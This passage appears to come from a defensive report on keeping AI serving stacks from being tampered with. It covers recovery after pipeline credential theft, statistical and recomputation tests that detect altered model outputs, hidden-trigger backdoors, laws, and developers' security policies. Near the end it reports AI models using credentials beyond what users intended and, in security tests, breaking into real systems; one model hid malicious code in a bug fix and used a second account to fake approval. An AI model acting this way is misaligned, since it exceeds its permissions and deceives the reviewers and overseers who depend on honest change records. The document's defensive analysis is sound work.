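A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. According to Appwrite, Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes, yet the maintainers began their response about 40 minutes after the first release. The LiteLLM quarantine came 1 hour and 13 minutes after the first report, according to PyPI's figures, or almost half an hour later than that, according to an NHS Digital alert. Before the 2025 theft at Grafana Labs, a researcher reported the vulnerable workflow through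 the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but nobody read the report in time. The theft began less than 11 hours after the flaw went live.

Fast detection limits what a thief can do with stolen secrets, but it rarely prevents the first theft because malware can copy a job's secrets in seconds.

### Recovery, step by step

#### Contain

Linden first stops its pipeline and freezes deployments so that the thief can't send anything more to production. Engineers disconnect suspect runners and laptops from the network but don't erase them, because investigators will need their contents. They direct customers to servers that match the approved record and save a copy of any that don't. If no server matches, Linden would shut the affected product down rather than keep serving replies it can't vouch for.

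A deployment freeze can also block the defenders' own changes. Grafana Labs paused all deployments in 2025, then found that it could not publish its announcement of the incident because its website was also managed as code. Staff eventually posted the announcement by hand.

#### Revoke

Linden next disables every credential that the affected jobs or machines could read, including those with no sign of misuse. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes malware that wipes files when the owner revokes a stolen token. Disconnecting and cleaning an infected machine before revoking its token prevents the wipe. If the token can change production, though, Linden would revoke it immediately, even if that meant losing the files on a laptop.

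The Trivy team replaced its secrets after the February theft but was attacked again with credentials that still worked. The team had not revoked everything at once. According to an advisory reproduced by Mondoo, the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a valid token to read the new secrets. Snyk quotes the team's admission that "attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

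The poisoned release of March 19 followed. Aqua Security contained it after about three hours, but three days later the attackers returned, published the two further images and made internal repositories public. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) writes for the Trivy team that it later did a full reset that invalidated all earlier credentials, and concedes that the team had not responded as effectively as it should have.

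To avoid a similar overlap, Linden disables the old credentials, confirms that they no longer work, and only then creates new ones from a clean machine. Some internal services will stop for a while. Temporary cloud keys that a role has already issued may keep working until they expire unless an administrator also blocks existing sessions. Signing certificates may need a phased revocation, like OpenAI's, so that genuine apps keep working.

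#### Find the access the attacker created

Replacing secrets doesn't block access that never relied on them, such as access through wfx-loot's changes to cloud trust policies or through the background service that the malicious Trivy program installed on developers' machines. Linden compares all its roles, trust policies, accounts, connected apps and workflows with a pre-theft list from the protected logs.

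Old branches need checking too, because any of them may contain a planted workflow. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM deleted about 6,000 open branches after its incident. If Linden finds a way the thief could have read the new secrets, it has to revoke those as well.

#### Rebuild from trusted source

Linden then chooses a commit from before the intrusion, checks it against copies on engineers' laptops and reviews every later change again. It builds on new runners with empty caches and fixed dependency versions. After the attack through its build cache, the TanStack team deleted all caches in its repositories the same evening.

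Older artifacts can be safe to use if their digests come from a trustworthy record. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) lists Trivy images as unaffected if users had referenced them by digest. LiteLLM published checksums for the earlier releases it had audited and issued a clean version from a new pipeline six days after the attack. Linden can't rebuild its model weights this way, so it restores them from an offline copy and checks them against the signed manifest.

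#### Redeploy and verify

Finally, Linden replaces every server in the serving stack, including those that showed no sign of tampering, and restores prompts, flags and filters from reviewed files. It runs the full reconciliation again before customers return. For the next few weeks, it watches for attempts to use the revoked credentials, which would show that someone still holds copies.

### Grafana Labs in May 2026

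Grafana Labs took two attempts to recover from the TanStack attack. It has published an unusually detailed timeline, with all times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11, 19:21 | Malicious code runs on the company's own runners and leaks credentials |
| May 14, 07:21 | The attacker makes a first malicious commit through an automation account, grafana-delivery-bot |
| May 14, 13:28 | The attacker begins copying repositories |
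| May 15, 20:57 | The extortion group publishes its demand |
| May 16, 08:30 | The security team learns of the demand |
| May 16, 17:39 | The team confirms the compromise and declares an incident |
| May 16, 21:10 | The team finishes suspending all GitHub apps |
| May 17, 16:40 | The team finishes finding and reverting the attacker's code changes |
| May 17, 23:23 | The team confirms that no potentially exposed credential still works |
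| May 18, 03:08 | A freeze begins on all non-critical code and deployments |
| May 26, 10:58 | The review of commits ends, and repositories start to reopen |

The malware ran about a minute after the first malicious TanStack package appeared on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* explains that Grafana Labs' pipeline installed the package automatically. An outside warning could not have come soon enough to prevent the installation.

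#### What the first response missed

The security team noticed the malware the same day and replaced many GitHub workflow tokens. Grafana Labs (2026) explained a week later that the team had wrongly judged one workflow to be unaffected and left its token valid. The attacker made the first malicious commit sixty hours after the malware ran and later copied all of the company's repositories.

The team had tried to work out which credentials the malware could have taken and replaced only those. This is quicker and less disruptive than replacing every credential, but missing even one stolen credential can leave the attacker with access. The team would have been less likely to miss one if it had already listed every secret that each workflow could read.

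The timeline shows no internal alert between the malicious commit and the ransom demand. Grafana Labs had put decoy credentials in more places after its 2025 incident, but an intruder with a working automation account had little need to try them. An alert for an automation account that suddenly copies many repositories might have cut the detection time from days to minutes.

#### The second response

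This time the team suspended all the apps within about three and a half hours of declaring the incident, rather than trying to guess which were safe. Confirming that the last exposed credential no longer worked took about 30 hours.

The company froze code and deployments only after that, more than 33 hours into the incident. By then it had apparently found and reverted the malicious commits. An earlier freeze would still have been safer, because the attacker's changes were in the repositories for most of the first day.

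Grafana Labs later scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 GitHub apps, removing several and reducing the permissions of others. Its engineers carried out 2,300 reviews of changes in one critical repository alone. The freeze lasted more than eight days, and a repository could reopen only after a full review and a switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The company also stopped letting its repositories push images directly to Docker Hub.

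Grafana Labs refused to pay the ransom, citing the FBI's advice. The stolen repositories contained source code, internal operational information, and business contacts' names and email addresses.

#### What Mandiant confirmed

Grafana Labs finished its own investigation on May 27 and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to check the result. Mandiant began querying Grafana's logs on June 1 and finished on June 18. It reported no evidence of code tampering in Grafana's public GitHub organizations or in the production repositories delivered to users.

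Mandiant's quoted finding is narrower than Grafana Labs' statement that the attacker downloaded its code but did not alter it. The timeline shows that the attacker made commits, which staff later reverted. The two accounts are compatible if those commits never affected the products, but the finding does not cover private repositories for internal tools. It also depends on logs that Grafana Labs collected, so an intruder who had been able to delete entries could have weakened the audit.

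Linden would need a wider audit. Its prompts, filter rules and deployment settings are in a private repository that customers never receive, and a change to any of them could alter every reply.

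## Testing a service's outputs for unauthorized changes

Linden's hourly comparison covers only the files and settings on its list. Testing the replies could reveal a change anywhere in the serving stack, including somewhere nobody thought to check. Customers can also run some of these tests, which don't require access to Linden's machines. But a language model's replies vary even when nothing has changed, so a tester has to distinguish normal variation from the effects of tampering.

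### Three faults that ordinary evaluations missed

The three faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 were accidental, but they show how long altered replies can go unexplained, even at a company with full access to its own systems.

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent requests to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Began September 4; complete on Anthropic's own platform by September 16 and on Amazon Bedrock by September 18 |
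| Wrong characters appeared in replies | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
| The engine sometimes dropped the most probable token | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late that month. The routing fault therefore lasted 30 days before the first fix. On September 12, Anthropic announced in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for every cause, although the routing fix had not yet reached all its servers.

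Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. These did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The dropped-token fault also depended on how many requests the server was processing together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so a prompt could fail once and work the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the underlying bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

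The company also had no clear way to match complaints to particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to a routine load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on production systems. The character test is easy to run and should catch the same fault if it recurs, but a thief who wanted to stay hidden would avoid causing such an obvious symptom.

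### Why identical requests get different replies

A model gives every possible next token a score. The inference engine converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the engine picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so identical requests should produce identical replies.

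The same model often gives different outputs for the same input because computers round numbers. If a machine keeps only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. When it adds a long list of numbers, the order affects the rounding and therefore the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produce 102 different totals when added in random orders.

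The order changes because a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. Batch size varies with traffic, which customers can't control. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason why replies vary at temperature zero. The same batch on the same machine gives the same result every time, although many engineers blame the variation on random timing inside the chip. Different types of chip and versions of the software cause further variation.

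These tiny rounding differences usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different replies to the same request, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero.

Linden therefore has to measure how much replies normally vary, rather than raise an alarm whenever a reply differs from a saved good one. A change smaller than this variation only shows up across many samples. Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the chip add numbers in a fixed order, which makes the computation somewhat slower. Linden could then look for exact matches on identical machines, but a service that uses several types of chip would still see differences.

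### Comparing replies with a reference model

Since replies to the same prompt vary, a tester can compare groups of replies instead of single ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each. Without a trusted copy, the tester can compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, which shows whether the service has changed but not whether it was right to begin with.

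The measure that worked best counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The test then computes a distance between the two groups:

distance = average matches within the reference group + average matches within the service's group − 2 × average matches between the groups

If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Suppose replies match in 20 of 50 positions within each group, but in only 14 positions between groups. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To check whether 12 is unusually large, the tester randomly shuffles the replies between the groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only five shuffles give a distance of 12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

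Gao and colleagues tried this test with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. They altered models by quantizing them (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money) or by adding watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). In the median case, the test detected the alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, much less often.

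The test could detect fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, even with prompts unrelated to that training. After a model was fine-tuned on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time using prompts from Wikipedia. Testing Linden's model with unrelated prompts may therefore reveal that someone has retrained it.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave outputs measurably different from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would have. Each audit on a single set of prompts cost at most $1. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, and saving money is a more likely reason than tampering. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints passed every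 test. The researchers disclosed this and said the company did not see the results before publication.

An hourly test of an unchanged service would raise about one false alarm a day at the 5% threshold used in the experiments. A stricter threshold would reduce these, but Linden would then need more replies to detect the same changes.

### Tracking token probabilities

The engine computes probabilities for thousands of possible tokens but outputs only one token, which discards much of the evidence of a change. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) show in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that, with these values, a single token of output can be enough to reveal a change.

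The method sends the letter "x" repeatedly and asks for one token each time. It averages each candidate token's log probability over one period and over a later one, then averages the absolute differences across tokens. Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.05 in the second. The differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.04. As before, shuffling the samples shows whether 0.04 is more than normal variation.

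Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. In the table, an accuracy score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method perfectly separated altered models from originals. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
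| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| The two-sample test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the two best methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking probabilities is that it costs less. It was also very sensitive to some changes, reliably detecting the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The two-sample test needed half of the weights to be missing to do the same.

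All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a common way of training adapters. In one of the five models, a single LoRA training step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. If a thief loaded a lightly trained adapter at Linden, the probabilities might shift too little to detect, though the adapter would still fail its digest check.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but could not confirm any of them. Two of the companies they asked did not reply, and two declined to give details. At least one change was probably harmless, because it affected only the token labels and not the probabilities. An outsider can do little with such an alert, but Linden's engineers could match each change to an approved deployment and investigate any that had no match.

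Limited access also restricts testing. Only 164 of the 710 working endpoints at OpenRouter, a gateway that resells many companies' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 began to fail through OpenRouter, though OpenAI's own interface still accepted them.

Linden can read probabilities directly from its inference engine, but this test would bypass the gateway, the router and the filters. If the test goes through the gateway, a thief who controls the gateway can recognize the letter "x" and return stored values. Chauvin and colleagues raise the same possibility for dishonest providers. Gateway code that acts only on one customer's requests would not affect the reply to "x".

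### Recomputing replies on trusted machines

An operator can check whether the approved model would have produced replies that the service has already given, instead of sending test prompts. A trusted machine with its own copy of the weights processes each request and reply together. This takes less work than generating the reply, because all the tokens are already available and can be processed at once.

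#### Checking the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as it runs. For every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the final layer and packs them into 258 bytes. A trusted machine then computes the same values and compares them with the server's record. The method uses large values because rounding affects small ones more.

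In tests on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed noticeably when the model and prompt were unaltered. The researchers then added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as to advertise a vitamin supplement or praise tacos. At least 67 values differed in every case, above the alarm threshold of 38. The method also detected every substituted model in the experiments. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

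These fingerprints don't prove that the approved model generated a reply. A thief could write any reply, process it with the approved model and save a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this weakness, in which a model that is cheaper to run generates the reply and the more expensive one only processes it.

#### Checking the choice of each token

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by also checking the random draw. Many engines sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence every time. If the trusted machine has the seed, it can repeat the draw.

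Suppose the temperature is 1, and the token "safe" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.1, while "secure" has 4.8 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the engine should choose "secure", which has the higher total. If the reply contains "safe" instead, the gap between the totals is 0.3. If it contains a token with a total of 1.4, the gap is 4.0, which is hard to explain by rounding. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest servers.

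In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest server and the checker. The method almost perfectly identified models quantized to 4 bits within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change to the model's working memory.

They also simulated a fault that made the engine ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the most probable ones. This resembles what a thief might do to the token selection in Linden's engine. The check found the fault in a Llama model, but with a larger Qwen model and a mixture of chips, it missed the mildest version, which picked between only the top two tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored its performance.

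A simpler check measures how unlikely each reply is under the trusted model, without using the seed. The researchers defeated it by adjusting the altered model's temperature until the average score looked normal. Their own check still detected the alteration.

The checker needs the weights, the sampling code and the seeds to use this method. Linden has all three, but its customers don't. Users of openly available models can run a partial check by requesting replies at temperature zero, which requires no seed, although a dishonest service could behave properly for those requests alone. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one verifies them, so an operator that uses it would have to adapt the check.

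### How many tests are enough

All of these methods work only if they examine a reply that the change affected. If a change affects a fraction p of test requests, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance requires about 3/p tests.

| Share of requests affected | Example | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
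| 16% | Anthropic's routing fault in its worst hour | 18 |
| 0.8% | The same fault in early August | 373 |
| 0.1% | | About 3,000 |
| 0.0004% | Upper limit for the same fault on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | About 750,000 |
| 0.0001% | One request in a million | About 3 million |

Running 373 tests at one an hour takes more than two weeks. Ordinary users encountered Anthropic's fault sooner because they sent many requests. Someone who sent 45 requests in early August had a 30% chance of encountering it at least once. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the incident had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

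The numbers in the table apply only if Linden can recognize every affected reply. If it can recognize only one in ten, it needs ten times as many tests. The numbers also depend on the tests being independent, which they may not be. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so 373 requests from one test account might have reached only healthy servers. Linden would do better to spread its tests over many accounts and locations.

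Three million tests would cost about $50 at GPT-4.1's prices if each needed only one token of output. With replies of 500 tokens, the output alone would cost $18,000. A large company could afford either, but would have to repeat the tests after every deployment.

### Changes that wait for a trigger

More tests don't help if none of them can trigger the change. Suppose a thief alters Linden's gateway so that it inserts a security flaw into code only when a request contains a secret phrase of four random words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^16 possible phrases. Linden's test accounts also can't trigger a change that affects only one customer's account. In both cases p is effectively zero, so the formula gives effectively no chance of detection however many tests Linden runs.

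If Linden recomputes replies to real traffic, it does not have to guess the trigger, because the customer or the thief supplies it. Linden only has to check one reply that the change affected. If it rechecks a random 1% of all replies, it has about a 10% chance of including at least one altered reply when there are ten, and a 95% chance when there are about 300. Rechecking every reply would always include the first altered one.

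*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar use of random checks in AI training. The project used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers and penalized invalid results. The people running those computers could not predict which results the project would check, so they had a reason to be honest every time. A thief with access to Linden's gateway would face the same uncertainty, as long as the thief can't see from the gateway which replies Linden selects.

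#### What rechecking costs

*INTELLECT-2* reports that a check can run up to 100 times faster than the original generation. Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious about the underlying work, saying that a machine processes known tokens three to five times as fast as it generates new ones. Suppose that Linden's average request and reply are 500 tokens each, and that reading a token takes one unit of work while generating one takes four. The original reply then takes 500 + 4 × 500 = 2,500 units, and the recheck takes 1,000 because it reads all 1,000 tokens. Rechecking every reply would require 40% more computing capacity, and rechecking 1% of replies would require 0.4% more.

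Linden can make better use of a limited number of rechecks by sampling a fixed number of replies from each customer instead of a random share of all replies. A change aimed at one customer may be extremely rare in overall traffic but affect 5% of that customer's replies. Rechecking 59 of that customer's replies gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered reply. For 10,000 customers, that is 590,000 rechecks, or about 3.5% of a week's traffic at 100,000 requests an hour, and it requires less than 2% more computing capacity.

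A test could include an altered reply and still miss it. The published results come from averages over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a single altered reply might barely change such an average. Linden would therefore also flag individual replies with very large gaps. A thief could keep the gaps small by switching only between tokens that were nearly tied, but would then have little freedom to change what the reply says.

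#### What rechecking can miss

The trusted machine has to be independent of production, because if both load the same altered engine from the registry, their outputs will match. If someone planted a trigger in the approved weights during training, the trusted copy will reproduce the malicious reply, and both this check and remote attestation will pass.

An altered gateway can also evade the check by recording the model's original reply and sending the customer a different one. To detect this, Linden would have to check the replies customers received. Customers who connect through their own software could return a digest of each reply, which Linden could compare with a digest of the reply it rechecked.

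Rechecking also requires keeping customers' conversations at least until the check finishes. Linden could limit the privacy risk by running the checks automatically, deleting each conversation that passes and letting an engineer read only those that fail. A company that promises to keep no conversations would have to recheck replies while handling the request, or rely on test prompts, which may never match a trigger.

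## What AI developers, standards and laws require

Few laws deal with the code that serves an AI model, so Linden could adopt all of the controls described so far or none of them. The new frontier AI laws apply to the largest developers and mostly require them to publish and follow safety rules. Where these laws mention tampering, it is usually tampering with the model's weights. Government guidance on pipelines is more specific but not binding.

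### Laws in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement covers tampering with weights as well as stealing them, but it doesn't extend to gateways, prompts or filters. Developers choose which protections to use.

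A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic keeps the framework it publishes under this law separate from its voluntary safety policy, so a promise made only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. The framework requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Linden, which tuned someone else's model, would probably be exempt.

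Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. An unauthorized change to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a wider definition that would include any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights. Neither definition would cover a thief who rewrote a system prompt or switched off a filter, because neither act changes the weights.

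New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's security commitment covers unauthorized releases, unauthorized access and model theft. Its detailed measures include checks of training data for tampering and security reviews of software interfaces that can reach unreleased weights, which should cover an inference engine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. METR (2025),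 a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example of the framework a developer might write to follow the safety and security chapter.

Another part of the AI Act comes closer to requiring protection against tampering with the serving stack. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". This duty has not yet taken effect, and it covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not general chat assistants.

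### Guidance and standards for pipelines

US agencies have published more practical advice. In joint guidance from 2023, the NSA and CISA recommend a two-person rule for all code updates. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, added a profile for generative AI to its Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for software producers. The table also includes SOC 2, an auditing standard that many cloud companies use to reassure customers.

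| Document | Status | What it asks for that affects serving code |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CISA's pipeline guidance | Recommendation | Two people for every code update, and as few long-lived credentials as possible |
| NIST's pipeline guide | Recommendation | Proof of identity from every person and program, and signed evidence of each build |
| NIST's profile for generative AI | Recommendation | Protection of weights and configuration parameters from unauthorized access and modification |
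| SLSA | Standard | Isolated builds and, at the highest source level, two-person review |
| SOC 2 | Standard | A process for authorizing, testing and approving changes |

NIST's profile is unusual in naming configuration parameters alongside weights. A company that followed it closely would have a reason to protect the settings an inference engine loads, though the profile does not specify how. Customers can make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract. For example, a hospital that buys Linden's assistant could require build records at SLSA Level 3.

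### RAND's levels and the separate goal of integrity

Many AI companies describe their security using five levels that RAND, a US research organization, proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a developer should be able to keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
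| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organizations in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organizations in their top-priority operations |

These levels are recommendations, and they measure protection against theft. Some of the recommended controls, such as limiting who can reach sensitive machines, also make tampering harder. But a developer could reach SL3 and still let a single engineer change the system prompt.

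Hidden loyalties are a different reason to treat integrity as a goal of its own. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe models secretly trained to advance one person's interests. The people they consider most likely to do this include the heads of AI companies, who already control the weights, so limits on copying the weights would not stop them. A developer would need controls that even its executives could not override alone, and tests for unexpected behaviour before release.

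Backdoors can also enter a model through its training data, before anyone uses a deployment credential. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would be as easy to make a model subtly loyal to a particular person or group. A developer that protects only its pipeline would still sign and deploy a backdoored model.

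### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most material. The framework that SB 53 requires includes how Anthropic protects model weights. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strongest wording on integrity is in the recommendations, where Anthropic says developers of sufficiently dangerous models should make catastrophic harm unlikely, even through "unauthorized access to or modification of models". This would probably require security close to RAND's SL4.

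For models that could automate AI research, the industry recommendations also cover malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. At that stage, it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific required controls. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it found these lists "overly rigid" and instead describes ten notable controls for protecting model weights. Several of these would also hinder someone using a stolen deployment credential.

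| Control | Effect on a thief who wants to change serving code |
|---|---|
| Sensitive operations must come from approved network locations | A stolen token fails on the thief's own machine, but may work inside a compromised build job |
| Privileged cloud identities must sign in again every hour | The thief has less time |
| A second employee approves access to weights and other sensitive resources | A single stolen account can't gain new access to those resources |
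| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Infostealers are harder to install, but production servers are outside the rule |
| Limits on outgoing data | Little, because an altered prompt or gateway doesn't require a large transfer |

Anthropic's list includes no equivalent of admission control for production servers. Anthropic may still use such a check, since the list covers only notable controls for weights.

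According to the same report, people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which hold most of the important code for model development and infrastructure but only some research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for security flaws and for differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. Automated tests then check that new infrastructure code doesn't break security rules, such as a ban on traffic between two machines. In May 2025, Anthropic had already listed change management and two-party authorization among the measures it used to protect weights.

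These controls also have to cover actions by Anthropic's own models. The February report says that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force changes onto a repository's main branch or used credentials in ways the user had not intended. Employees see many of the commands that Anthropic's coding agent proposes, but the company found this review weak because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely.

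#### Who is outside the stated protection

Anthropic does not claim that its current measures stop "sophisticated insiders" or states with novel attack methods. It defines these insiders to include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That presumably covers many of the engineers who run its inference servers. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the insider exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders.

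An outside criminal who steals one of these engineers' credentials is harder to classify. Anthropic's protections are meant to stop the criminal but not the engineer, yet the criminal would have the engineer's permissions until another check, such as whether the connection comes from an approved network location, distinguished the two.

#### Checking which model produced a reply

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, sets public goals rather than firm commitments. Its stated security aim is to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of models. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless integrity fault.

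The token-signing prototype in Anthropic's roadmap is the closest its published plans come to the recomputation tests described earlier. Signed tokens could expose a gateway that rewrites replies if a program beyond the gateway checks the signatures. The roadmap doesn't specify where the checks happen or what share of production traffic the prototype covers.

Anthropic has also changed its view of isolated networks. In May, it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had tested important workloads in prototype isolated environments and planned to deploy inference systems in such environments soon. It used the prototypes to test how isolation affected productivity, and they did not include physical security to match the network isolation.

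### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a formal process to authorize, test and approve changes before deployment of models with dangerous capabilities, with approval by several people for critical infrastructure. It also calls for vetting of outside software and regular third-party audits. These commitments are voluntary, and the framework does not explain how OpenAI enforces the approvals. After the Axios and TanStack incidents, OpenAI described its new package checks in much more detail than the framework does.

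The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links its security recommendations to RAND's levels and mainly addresses the theft of weights. Google's most detailed public account of how it protects the integrity of serving code is its description of Binary Authorization for Borg, which is engineering documentation rather than a safety commitment.

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from hacking and theft. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. xAI dealt more directly with serving software when it promised, after the Grok changes, that employees would not be able to edit the prompt without review.

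METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 developers including these five, has the same emphasis. One element it identifies is security for model weights, which it defines as measures to prevent access by unauthorized actors. Comparing developers on this element alone would reveal little about who can change a live service.

### Changes after the incidents of summer 2026

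In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute then reported on its own test, in which it deliberately gave models internet access. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of Anthropic's second Risk Report, says that ten of 122 runs led to unauthorized actions against real targets.

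In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It hid the code inside a real bug fix and used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. This two-account attack defeats ordinary code review, and the model didn't have to steal either account to attempt it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, lists changes to both its test environments and its wider infrastructure. For tests, a new classifier blocks a model's attempts to escape before they run, and outside testers have to follow stricter rules on isolation. The changes to its wider infrastructure matter more for serving code:

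- Fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.
- Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- More of the activity on individual machines is visible to security staff.

Anthropic made most of these infrastructure changes between April, when its security team began a company-wide effort, and the July incidents. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The February report had already described automated review of infrastructure code before it is merged. In October the company added security goals for its data centres and for servers that it manages directly.

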